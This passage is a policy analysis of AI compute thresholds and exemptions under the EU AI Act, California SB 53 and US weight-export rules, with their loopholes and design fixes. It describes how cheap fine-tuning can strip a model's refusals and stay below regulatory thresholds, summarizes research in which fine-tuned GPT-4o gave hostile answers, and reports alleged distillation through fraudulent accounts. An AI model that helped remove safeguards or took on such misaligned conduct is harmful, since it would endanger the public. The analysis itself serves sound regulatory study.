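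Unlike the US measure of chip speed, the EU count ignores bit length, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly reports 9.9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used nearly 1.3 × 10^25.

Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on specially chosen data, and generating private training data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

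The guidelines leave out several other kinds of computation:

- generating training data that is publicly accessible
- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that fail, or that only teach the researchers something
- training separate models that score answers during training
- training a larger "teacher" model from which the new one learns

Excluding evaluations is sensible, because counting them would give developers near the threshold a reason to test less. The exclusion for public data is odder, because the same computation counts if the developer keeps the resulting data private but not if it publishes them. The Commission excludes public data because developers may be unable to tell them apart from everything else on the internet.

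Developers have to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but they bear the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

The Commission says that the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" can change. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2023 might therefore escape the duties in 2026, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before.

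### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed many rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for those on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date is probably an error, not a sign of a new version.

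The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) The Office sent questions about data and copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published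 a detailed summary of their training data. It sent separate questions about safety and security to developers including some of the most advanced.

As Mondaq describes them, these requests were about how developers meet their duties, not whether their compute figures were right. They therefore don't address a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in the EU, American and British approaches, which all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

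Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines treat everything that one developer builds on the same large training run as a single model, so an updated version of an old model may get the later deadline too.

### California and New York

The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 has crossed the threshold.

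Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the Trump administration later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) pointed out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the order did not say whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold. A developer could have read it as exempting a model trained in two separate stages, each below the threshold.

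The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York are a poor guide to what a company can afford to train. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million. That estimate is at least plausible, since a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 paired the same compute threshold with a cost of $100 million. A well-funded start-up could pay for such a run before it had much revenue, and would escape California's heaviest duties.

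A company is less likely to do the opposite and hold down its revenue to stay exempt. A developer expecting $520 million in revenue would have to turn away $20 million of business to avoid writing and publishing safety documents.

### Gaps in the definitions

#### Computation after training

Neither the EU nor California counts the compute a model uses while answering, such as to reason through more steps or make many attempts, toward its training threshold. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away needs perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute per answer.

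Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They warn that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

Training a smaller model and using more computation per answer would be an expensive way for a popular product to avoid a training threshold. Suppose a large model costs one cent per answer and a smaller one needs a dollar's worth of computation to answer equally well. Training the smaller model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves about $111 million. At a million answers a day, the extra running cost would use up that saving in less than four months. But someone who needs only a thousand answers would pay $1,000 instead of $10, which would hardly deter a person planning serious harm.

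#### Reuse of earlier models

Developers can also build a new model from existing models, either by merging the weights of several or by enlarging a small one and training it further. The EU guidelines address the simplest version of this gap by adding the computation used to train the earlier models to the new model's total. A model merged from two others, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would therefore exceed the threshold.

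However, the Commission's guidelines count the computation that developers used, not what an equally good model would have needed from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging an existing model saves between 20% and 76% of the training compute. With the largest saving, a developer could stay at 10^25 FLOP and have a model that would otherwise have taken about 4.2 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust the count for such savings, but the guidelines contain no such adjustment. It would be hard to apply anyway, because the saving varies widely between cases.

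A company that modifies someone else's model usually has no duties as its provider unless the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

#### Several models working together

An AI system may use one model to plan a task, others to carry out the parts and another to check the results. Ansari notes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent once a developer gives it tools, memory and a program that directs its work. The EU's rule on merged weights doesn't appear to apply to models that stay separate, so ten models in one system, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would all fall below the threshold.

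That doesn't make them as capable as one model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, although they may catch each other's mistakes. This gap probably matters most for long tasks that divide easily into parts.

#### Better training methods

The biggest gap in compute thresholds would arise even if nobody tried to avoid them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, faster than the halving every nine months mentioned earlier. At the slow end, the compute needed would fall tenfold in just over two years, and at the fast end in less than seven months.

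The European Commission can respond by changing the EU threshold without new legislation or by designating individual models below it. California would have to amend its statute.

| Gap | EU AI Act and guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded data | No express rule |
| Merging or enlarging earlier models | Counts the computation spent, without adjusting for savings | Counts later modifications; no express rule on merging |
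| Extra computation while answering users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Separate models working together | Apparently counts each alone | No express rule |
| Better training methods | Commission can move the threshold or designate a model | Needs new legislation |

Spreading training over many sites leaves the legal count unchanged, though Barnett warns that it could make large runs harder to monitor.

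### How many models cross each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each threshold would cover. They projected the world's total AI computation, assuming it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They then allocated 30 to 40% of it to training models that companies release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

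| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These figures are not counts of models with legal duties. The EU doesn't regulate models offered only in China, for instance, and the forecast doesn't count modified versions of existing models. The forecast also draws on a database of notable models, which misses some smaller ones.

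Early counts roughly fit the forecast. Pistillo and Villalobos reported around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of December 2024 and none above 10^26. If the number above 10^25 kept growing by ten every four months after April 2025, it would reach about 80 in December 2026 and 140 at the end of 2028. The 2028 figure is well inside Kumar and Manning's range, although they expect growth to speed up. But part of the early rise may reflect new estimates for old models. The forecast is hard to check against later releases because leading developers mostly don't publish their training compute.

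The largest models have probably far exceeded both thresholds. Kumar and Manning cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the compute used to train frontier models. The largest model in April 2025 had already passed 10^26 FLOP, so if that pace continued, the largest in December 2026 took more than 10^27. California's threshold would then be about a tenth of the largest model's training compute, and the EU's about a hundredth.

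### Whether developers hold models below a threshold

No published study appears to have tested whether developers shrink training runs to avoid these laws, and no developer appears to have clearly stated in public that it did so. This absence is weak evidence either way, because the duties are recent and a company has little reason to announce such a decision.

A test would look for bunching, as economists did with Pakistani taxpayers, but there are too few models for that so far. In the earlier invented example, a compliance cost of $10 million led developers to shrink a tenth of the runs planned between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. About 28 models lay between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. If a tenth of the models planned for that range were missing, the shortage would be about three models, which could easily be chance. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 84 models in the same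 range by the end of 2028, so even then the shortage would be only about nine.

Measurement error is just as serious a problem. In the same example, only runs planned at up to 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP were affected. The EU's 30% margin of error is wider than that range, so honest mistakes could hide the whole effect. Outsiders' estimates, which often depend on guesses about a model's size and training data, are unlikely to be more precise.

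Researchers would therefore need records of chip use that developers had no reason to distort, much as social security data revealed the true size of French firms. They would also need a baseline, which could be models from before the duties began or developers that don't sell in Europe. Kumar and Manning's forecast is a third option because it rests on data from before 2024, but its range is far too wide to reveal a small shortage.

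A comparison would also help separate legal motives from commercial ones. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that compute differs from the measures used in most size-based rules. Banks generally want to grow, even if larger banks face stricter rules. But developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold only strengthens that motive.

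Ball's examples show how strong the commercial motive to make models smaller is by itself. Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, released a model that outperformed the year-old original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Ball also repeats a rumour that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it served to customers by 80 to 90%. Both examples date from more than a year before the EU's duties took effect.

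If developers are saving compute for commercial reasons, models of every size should get smaller, whereas if they are avoiding regulation, models should cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. That cluster should appear only after the law does, and should move if legislators move the threshold. Many efficient models somewhere below 10^25 FLOP would therefore not show whether developers were avoiding regulation.

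### Critics and defenders

Critics argue that compute thresholds are a poor measure of risk and encourage developers to game them. According to Ansari, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote that the EU threshold encourages developers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

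Defenders reply that a first filter need not be precise. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, as does Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024. Transformer proposes that regulators use compute to choose which models to test, and impose restrictions only if the tests find something dangerous. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, which would hurt start-ups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are often available only after release.

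Transformer also argues that frontier developers are very unlikely to cheat, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught eventually. The argument is persuasive for the largest training runs, but much less so for runs near the EU threshold. The table uses the earlier rental price of $2 per H100-hour and two invented compliance costs.

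| Training compute | Cost of the run | Compliance at $2 million, as a share | Compliance at $10 million, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $11 million | 18% | 89% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $112 million | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.1 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A developer with a billion-dollar run would gain almost nothing by avoiding either compliance cost, and would have to give up 99% of its compute to get below the EU threshold. For a small company planning a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP, compliance could be one of the larger items in the budget. Small developers far from the frontier therefore have the strongest incentive to shrink their runs, and their models are less likely to be the first with a new dangerous ability.

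Penalties for lying also deter large companies more than small ones. Suppose compliance costs €2 million. A small company facing the maximum fine of €15 million can expect to save money by lying unless it thinks the chance of being caught is more than 13%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a chance of less than 1% is enough to deter it. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and a large company has more employees who might use it.

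Gaming is therefore a weak objection to thresholds as a way of finding new dangers at the frontier. A stronger objection is that thresholds miss risk, and this problem grows as models rely more on computation after training. When Transformer published its defence of thresholds, it could still say that the best language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Ansari now thinks training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. Transformer had anticipated the problem and suggested also counting computation after training, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. An early draft of the vetoed California bill included a similar performance test, but SB 53 does not.

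Ball also argues that regulators have no good way to keep a threshold up to date. If they raise it as frontier models use more compute, it covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities without any oversight. If they leave it where it is, it eventually covers much of the industry.

Kumar and Manning forecast that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 165 models by the end of 2028, while a moving threshold at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. At the invented cost of $2 million each, compliance for all 165 would cost $330 million, less than a third of the cost of one run of 10^27 FLOP. That is a smaller burden than Ball suggests, though it would fall mostly on companies much poorer than the frontier developers. A shortage of regulators may be a bigger problem than the cost of compliance. Kumar and Manning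 warn that governments that underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity to apply their own rules.

The moving threshold has the weakness Ball describes. If the frontier grows 4 to 5 times a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, a model right at the threshold this year could be matched next year by one using 12 to 15 times less compute than the new threshold. Transformer proposed raising the threshold only after models at the current level had proved harmless in tests, so that no model known to be dangerous would become exempt. Neither the EU nor California ties its threshold to test results.

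## Exemptions for published and modified model weights

Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like for the price of the storage, whereas a Chinese company that wants another thousand H100s has to obtain each chip. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. A supplier can stop delivering chips and a data centre can end a rental, but a developer that publishes its weights can't recall them because it doesn't know who has them.

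A single leak can make a rule on model weights fail completely. BIS recognised this in January 2025 when it wrote the only US export control on weights, but it exempted any weights that a developer chose to publish.

### The American control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology. BIS would normally refuse applications unless the weights were going to one of 18 allied destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places or in the United States could use a licence exception if they met security conditions, even for sites in most other countries.

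BIS left out smaller models because copies were already stored worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones. It exempted published weights partly because nobody was known to have published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies had built leading translation software on them.

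The exemption would have started to matter once someone published a model above the threshold, and two further provisions covered that case.

One exemption covered companies that trained a published model further and kept the result private. The new weights stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. If training such a model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 3 × 10^25 of its own and export the result without a licence.

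The other provision exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the reference amount. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a stronger one was free. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this threshold would therefore "float upwards" as developers published better models. Chinese developers could have raised it as easily as American ones.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it removed the control on weights, including the part on foreign-trained models, as Holland & Knight report. None of this was ever tried, so we can only argue about whether the exemption would have changed anyone's behaviour.

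### Would the exemption have rewarded publication?

The case against the exemption rests on three premises: getting a licence is burdensome, publication is lawful, and a developer loses little by publishing. If all three hold, a developer that can't get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil might instead publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army.

The first premise holds only for some developers. The control applied to the weights, and BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. An American company could therefore have kept its weights in the United States and continued selling access to the model to customers in Brazil or India. The licence requirement mattered mainly to a developer that wanted to send its weights to a company outside the allied destinations, such as an Indian bank that insists on running the model on its own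 machines. That developer would probably have lost the sale.

Publication was plainly lawful under the rule, much as it had been for encryption source code after 2000.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from selling access to a closed model, and the licence requirement would cost it $50 million in lost foreign sales. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the same model and undercut it. Publishing pays only if the developer would lose less than 5% of its revenue, which seems very unlikely for a leading model. Publishing would also reveal technical details to competitors and make the model impossible to withdraw later.

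Some companies lose little by publishing model weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that open models would keep it from depending on a competitor's technology. Other developers publish to attract programmers, or to sell the computing power that runs the models. But these companies had reason to publish even without export controls, so the exemption would mostly not have changed their behaviour.

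Developers' behaviour after BIS shelved the rule in May 2025 also suggests that they decide whether to publish weights mainly for other reasons. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish. The next month OpenAI published two open-weight language models, its first since 2019, but kept its strongest models closed. Neither company faced a licence requirement for weights at the time.

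The exemption could still have led an undecided developer to publish its weights, perhaps one somewhat behind the frontier with few paying customers and a lot of interest from abroad. Such cases would be rare, but a single one could outweigh the exports the control prevents. Suppose the control stops 20 exports, each to a single company, and leads one developer to publish. If a publication does 50 times as much harm as one of those exports, net prevention is (20 − 50) / 20, or −150%. The figure of 50 is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one.

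### What the European Union exempts

Publishers gain much less from the EU's exemption. The AI Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write it for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

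To qualify, the developer has to publish the model's weights and a description of its architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer can't make money from it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a second, paid licence for commercial users disqualifies a model. So does collecting personal data from people who want access, unless the data are used only for security.

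The European exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which regulators presume above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer can't escape the heaviest duties by publishing weights. This is almost the reverse of the American design, which exempted published weights regardless of the model's size. If anything, an open developer in Europe has slightly more reason than a closed one to stay below the threshold, because an open developer that crosses it loses the exemption as well as taking on the new duties.

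The European Commission (2025) expects developers to keep assessing and reducing a model's risks for as long as it is in use, which is hard to do once the weights are published. If a developer that has kept its weights private discovers after six months that its model can help with a dangerous task, it can start blocking those requests. A developer that has published its weights can issue a warning and a safer version, but the old copies keep working. The Commission also won't remove a model from the systemic-risk category on the basis of its safeguards. This policy is sound, especially for published weights, because anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards.

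### The one-third rule

Anyone who downloads a published model can change it, so the Commission had to decide when the changed model becomes the modifier's responsibility. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

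For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifications is 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model would normally have no duties as a provider. One that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Those who modify less powerful models have to document only their own changes and the data they added.

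The costs in this table assume the earlier rental price of $2 per H100-hour.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | Approximate cost of that much computation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | $1.1 million |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $11 million |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | $112 million |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.7 million |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $37,000 |

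The last two rows are for modifiers that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. Many developers keep this figure secret, so a modifier has a reason to produce an estimate, preferably a high one. In the worked example, estimating the original at 3 × 10^25 gives the modifier three times the allowance it would have if it said it couldn't estimate the figure.

The allowance also grows with the original model's training compute. A company that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model faces the full systemic-risk duties. If it uses the same amount to modify someone else's model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it probably faces none, although the modified model is likely to be more capable than the new one. The original developer remains responsible for the original model, but perhaps nobody is responsible for what the extra training added.

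Modifications can also add up. If three unrelated companies modify the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model one after another, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, their combined training compute nearly equals the original's, but each company has used less than a third of the original amount.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original developer can't use the allowance because its later work counts as part of the same model. Companies also can't easily escape the rules by using a model whose developer has excluded use in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider.

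The European Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But the guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says it will still need to assess individual cases. A regulator could therefore argue that a much smaller modification was significant, though a company that had relied on the published figure would have a good counterargument.

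### How much a small modification can change

Suppose the 3 × 10^25 model has 300 billion parameters, and someone trains it further on 10 million tokens of text chosen to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The formula for training compute gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for this further training. The one-third threshold is more than 500,000 times higher. The computation would cost about $20 at the same rental price, though preparing the text and getting the software to work would cost more.

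Research supports the worry that training on this scale can change a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave almost no such answers. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

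Training a model to comply with harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it more capable of harm. Before OpenAI published its open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that it was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but today's are much stronger, and removing the safeguards from a stronger model exposes more dangerous capabilities.

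Some safeguards are also harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. But that is about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in their original training, so even this unusually demanding test was about 600 times below the one-third threshold.

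The share of training compute is a reasonable guide to how much general ability a modifier has added, but a very poor guide to whether they have removed a safeguard. A threshold low enough to catch removed safeguards would also cover almost everyone who adapts a model for customer service or medical notes, and a person planning an attack wouldn't notify the Commission anyway.

### Distillation

A company can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. If the strong model shows its reasoning, the new model can learn from that too. No weights cross a border, so a licence requirement for weights, such as the US control of January 2025, would not stop it.

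Training one model on another's outputs is common and often lawful. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 reasoning model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error on problems, without R1's answers.

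The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek responded in September, when *Nature* published its work on R1. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text those models had written.

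In February 2026, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that people linked to DeepSeek had circumvented OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

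Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data. Such records can be good evidence of who asked the questions, but outsiders can't inspect them, and they don't show what anyone did with the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse and have called for tighter export controls. DeepSeek's denial concerns R1, not the later conduct that OpenAI and Anthropic described.

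The quantities are at least large enough to be useful. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. But 16 million exchanges is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. DeepSeek's alleged share of the exchanges is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for those models, so on these figures it would explain much less of the company's progress.

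Nobody enforced the control on weights, so none of this is displacement caused by it. Distillation would still have weakened the control. If a developer had distilled a closed American model into its own model and published the result, anyone could have downloaded a model with those abilities without a licence. If the new model was also the best published one, it would have raised the floating threshold, allowing American companies to export weaker closed models without a licence.

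## Designing thresholds and exemptions that are harder to exploit

Redrafting a rule cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. Officials have more room to improve rules on chips, rented computing power and large developers, because they can change where a threshold is set, what it measures and how suddenly the duties begin. Most changes that close a loophole also create work for people who never meant to exploit it.

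### Where the line runs

Until 1996, the US Treasury used four features, including central management and unlimited life, to tell corporations from partnerships. The government taxes a corporation's profits twice, once in the company and again when shareholders receive them, but taxes a partnership's profits only once. Lawyers developed the limited liability company, which gave its owners most of the economic advantages of a corporation but had too few of the four features to count as one. The Treasury then dropped the test and, roughly speaking, treated a business as a corporation only if the public could trade its shares. Businesses that need a stock exchange to raise money can't easily avoid the new rule.

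*Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach 1999) uses this episode to argue that tax lines should be drawn where they distort behaviour least. The law should generally tax an item like its closest substitute, but it should be more cautious about taxing things that people readily give up, because such a tax makes them rearrange their affairs and raises little money. The model in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach 2000) suggests that taxing close substitutes alike often matters more than this caution. This implies that lines should fall where the products on either side are poor substitutes for each other.

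Weisbach also gives a way to recognise a badly drawn legal line. Suppose ten similar businesses would each owe $100 if they counted as corporations. A test based on public trading covers six of them on paper, but one restructures to avoid the tax, so the tax raises $500. Adding the four-factor test covers all ten on paper, but four restructure, so the tax raises $600. The extra test would have raised another $500 if no business had restructured, but it raised only $100, so it costs taxpayers about five dollars for every dollar it brings in. A chip regulator could similarly compare what a wider rule would cover if nobody reacted with what it would actually stop.

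The argument needs adjusting for rules against misuse. Weisbach mostly sets aside taxes meant to correct harm and looks for ways to raise money without changing people's behavior, whereas a chip regulator wants some buyers to change theirs. That regulator has to judge an exempt chip by how well it serves the dangerous use, because a chip could be a poor substitute for most customers and still be good enough for a weapons laboratory. The market may also have no gap between products where the line could be drawn, as Goodman and colleagues found with commercial computers in the 1990s. Moving the line down to the next real gap would then bring many ordinary products under control.

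### One measure or several

A rule with two measures can apply when a product crosses both thresholds (joint criteria) or either one (alternative criteria). A regulator can also combine the measures into one score. In this hypothetical example, the thresholds are a speed of 4,000 TPP and a memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s. The regulator divides each of the product's figures by its threshold and averages the results. The rule applies if the score is 1 or higher.

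| Chip | Speed | Bandwidth | Joint criteria | Alternative criteria | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data-centre chip | 10,000 | 4,000 | Controlled | Controlled | 1.92, controlled |
| Version with slower memory | 10,000 | 2,900 | Exempt | Controlled | 1.73, controlled |
| Version with a slower processor | 3,900 | 4,000 | Exempt | Controlled | 1.15, controlled |
| Version slower in both respects | 3,900 | 2,900 | Exempt | Exempt | 0.97, exempt |
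| Ordinary gaming card | 5,000 | 1,500 | Exempt | Controlled | 0.88, exempt |

Joint criteria, which cover a chip only if it exceeds every limit, encourage redesign because the manufacturer has to give up only one quality and can choose the one its customers value least. It could also sell two versions, one with fast processors and one with fast memory. A buyer could then train models on the first and run them on the second, losing little except the convenience of owning one kind of chip. The 2022 US chip rule had this weakness, and Nvidia made the H800 exempt by slowing only its connections to other chips.

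Under alternative criteria, a manufacturer gains nothing by weakening a single quality. To escape control, it has to weaken every quality that exceeds its threshold, which makes the chip worse at both kinds of work. But the rule also controls the gaming card, which wasn't designed to avoid controls. The combined score leaves the gaming card uncontrolled and still controls both one-sided versions, but its weights build in a fixed judgement about which quality matters more. MTOPS, the computer score of the 1990s, had to be replaced partly because its weights were no longer appropriate. None of these designs helps if the decisive quality isn't measured, as with the H20's memory in 2023.

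### Sudden and gradual duties

Legislators can often replace a notch with a rule under which a small change in circumstances has only a small legal effect. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) calls this a sliding scale.

Germany has tried both kinds of exemption on the same levy, which electricity users paid to finance renewable energy. The government exempted factories that used a lot of power so that they wouldn't lose business to foreign competitors. Under the rules in force until 2012, a plant could qualify if it had used more than 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) two years earlier and its firm's electricity costs were high enough. It then paid the full levy on an amount equal to a tenth of that earlier use and almost nothing on the rest. At the 2010 rate, a plant using 10 GWh would have owed about €205,000 without the exemption and €25,000 with it. Because the exemption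 applied above the threshold, a plant just below it could save about €180,000 by using more electricity.

From 2013, the exemption threshold was 1 GWh. Every plant paid the full levy on its first GWh, and exempt plants paid a tenth of the levy on the next 9 GWh. A plant that just reached the new threshold therefore saved nothing, and one that used 1.1 GWh saved about €4,750.

Gerster and Lamp (2024) estimated the effects of both designs in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*. They studied the old design by comparing plants just above and just below the 10 GWh threshold in 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis made it hard to adjust consumption to qualify. They studied the new design by matching newly exempt plants with similar plants that still paid. Exempt plants increased their electricity use by about 3% under the new design and by roughly ten times as much under the old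 one. Neither exemption had a significant effect on sales, export share or employment.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Gerster and Lamp's 2023 working paper estimates that the old design increased electricity use by 3.2 GWh per plant, about a third of earlier use, but the uncertainty range runs from under 0.5 GWh to almost 6 GWh. The two estimates also use different methods and cover plants of different sizes. Clear bunching above 10 GWh appeared only in 2010. Paperwork evidently held some firms back, since about a quarter of eligible plants never claimed the exemption. In a simulation without this paperwork and with the much higher 2017 levy, bunching added 1,144 GWh of electricity use.

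Phasing in compliance costs can reduce how much developers shrink training runs to avoid AI rules, as the earlier invented example illustrates. There, a compliance cost of $10 million at 10^26 FLOP led developers to shrink a tenth of the runs planned between 10^26 and 10^27. If the law instead introduced the same duties in four steps of $2.5 million, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across that range, developers would still shrink a tenth of the runs, because each step would affect a fortieth of them. But the largest reduction in any one run would be about 6% instead of 21%. If the cost rose smoothly from nothing at 10^26 to $10 million at 10^27, developers wouldn't shrink any runs, because making a model larger would add ten times as much value as compliance cost.

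The drawback is that a model just above the threshold then faces hardly any duties. Some duties are also hard to scale down. A developer can test for fewer dangers, but protecting only half of a model's weights from theft makes little sense.

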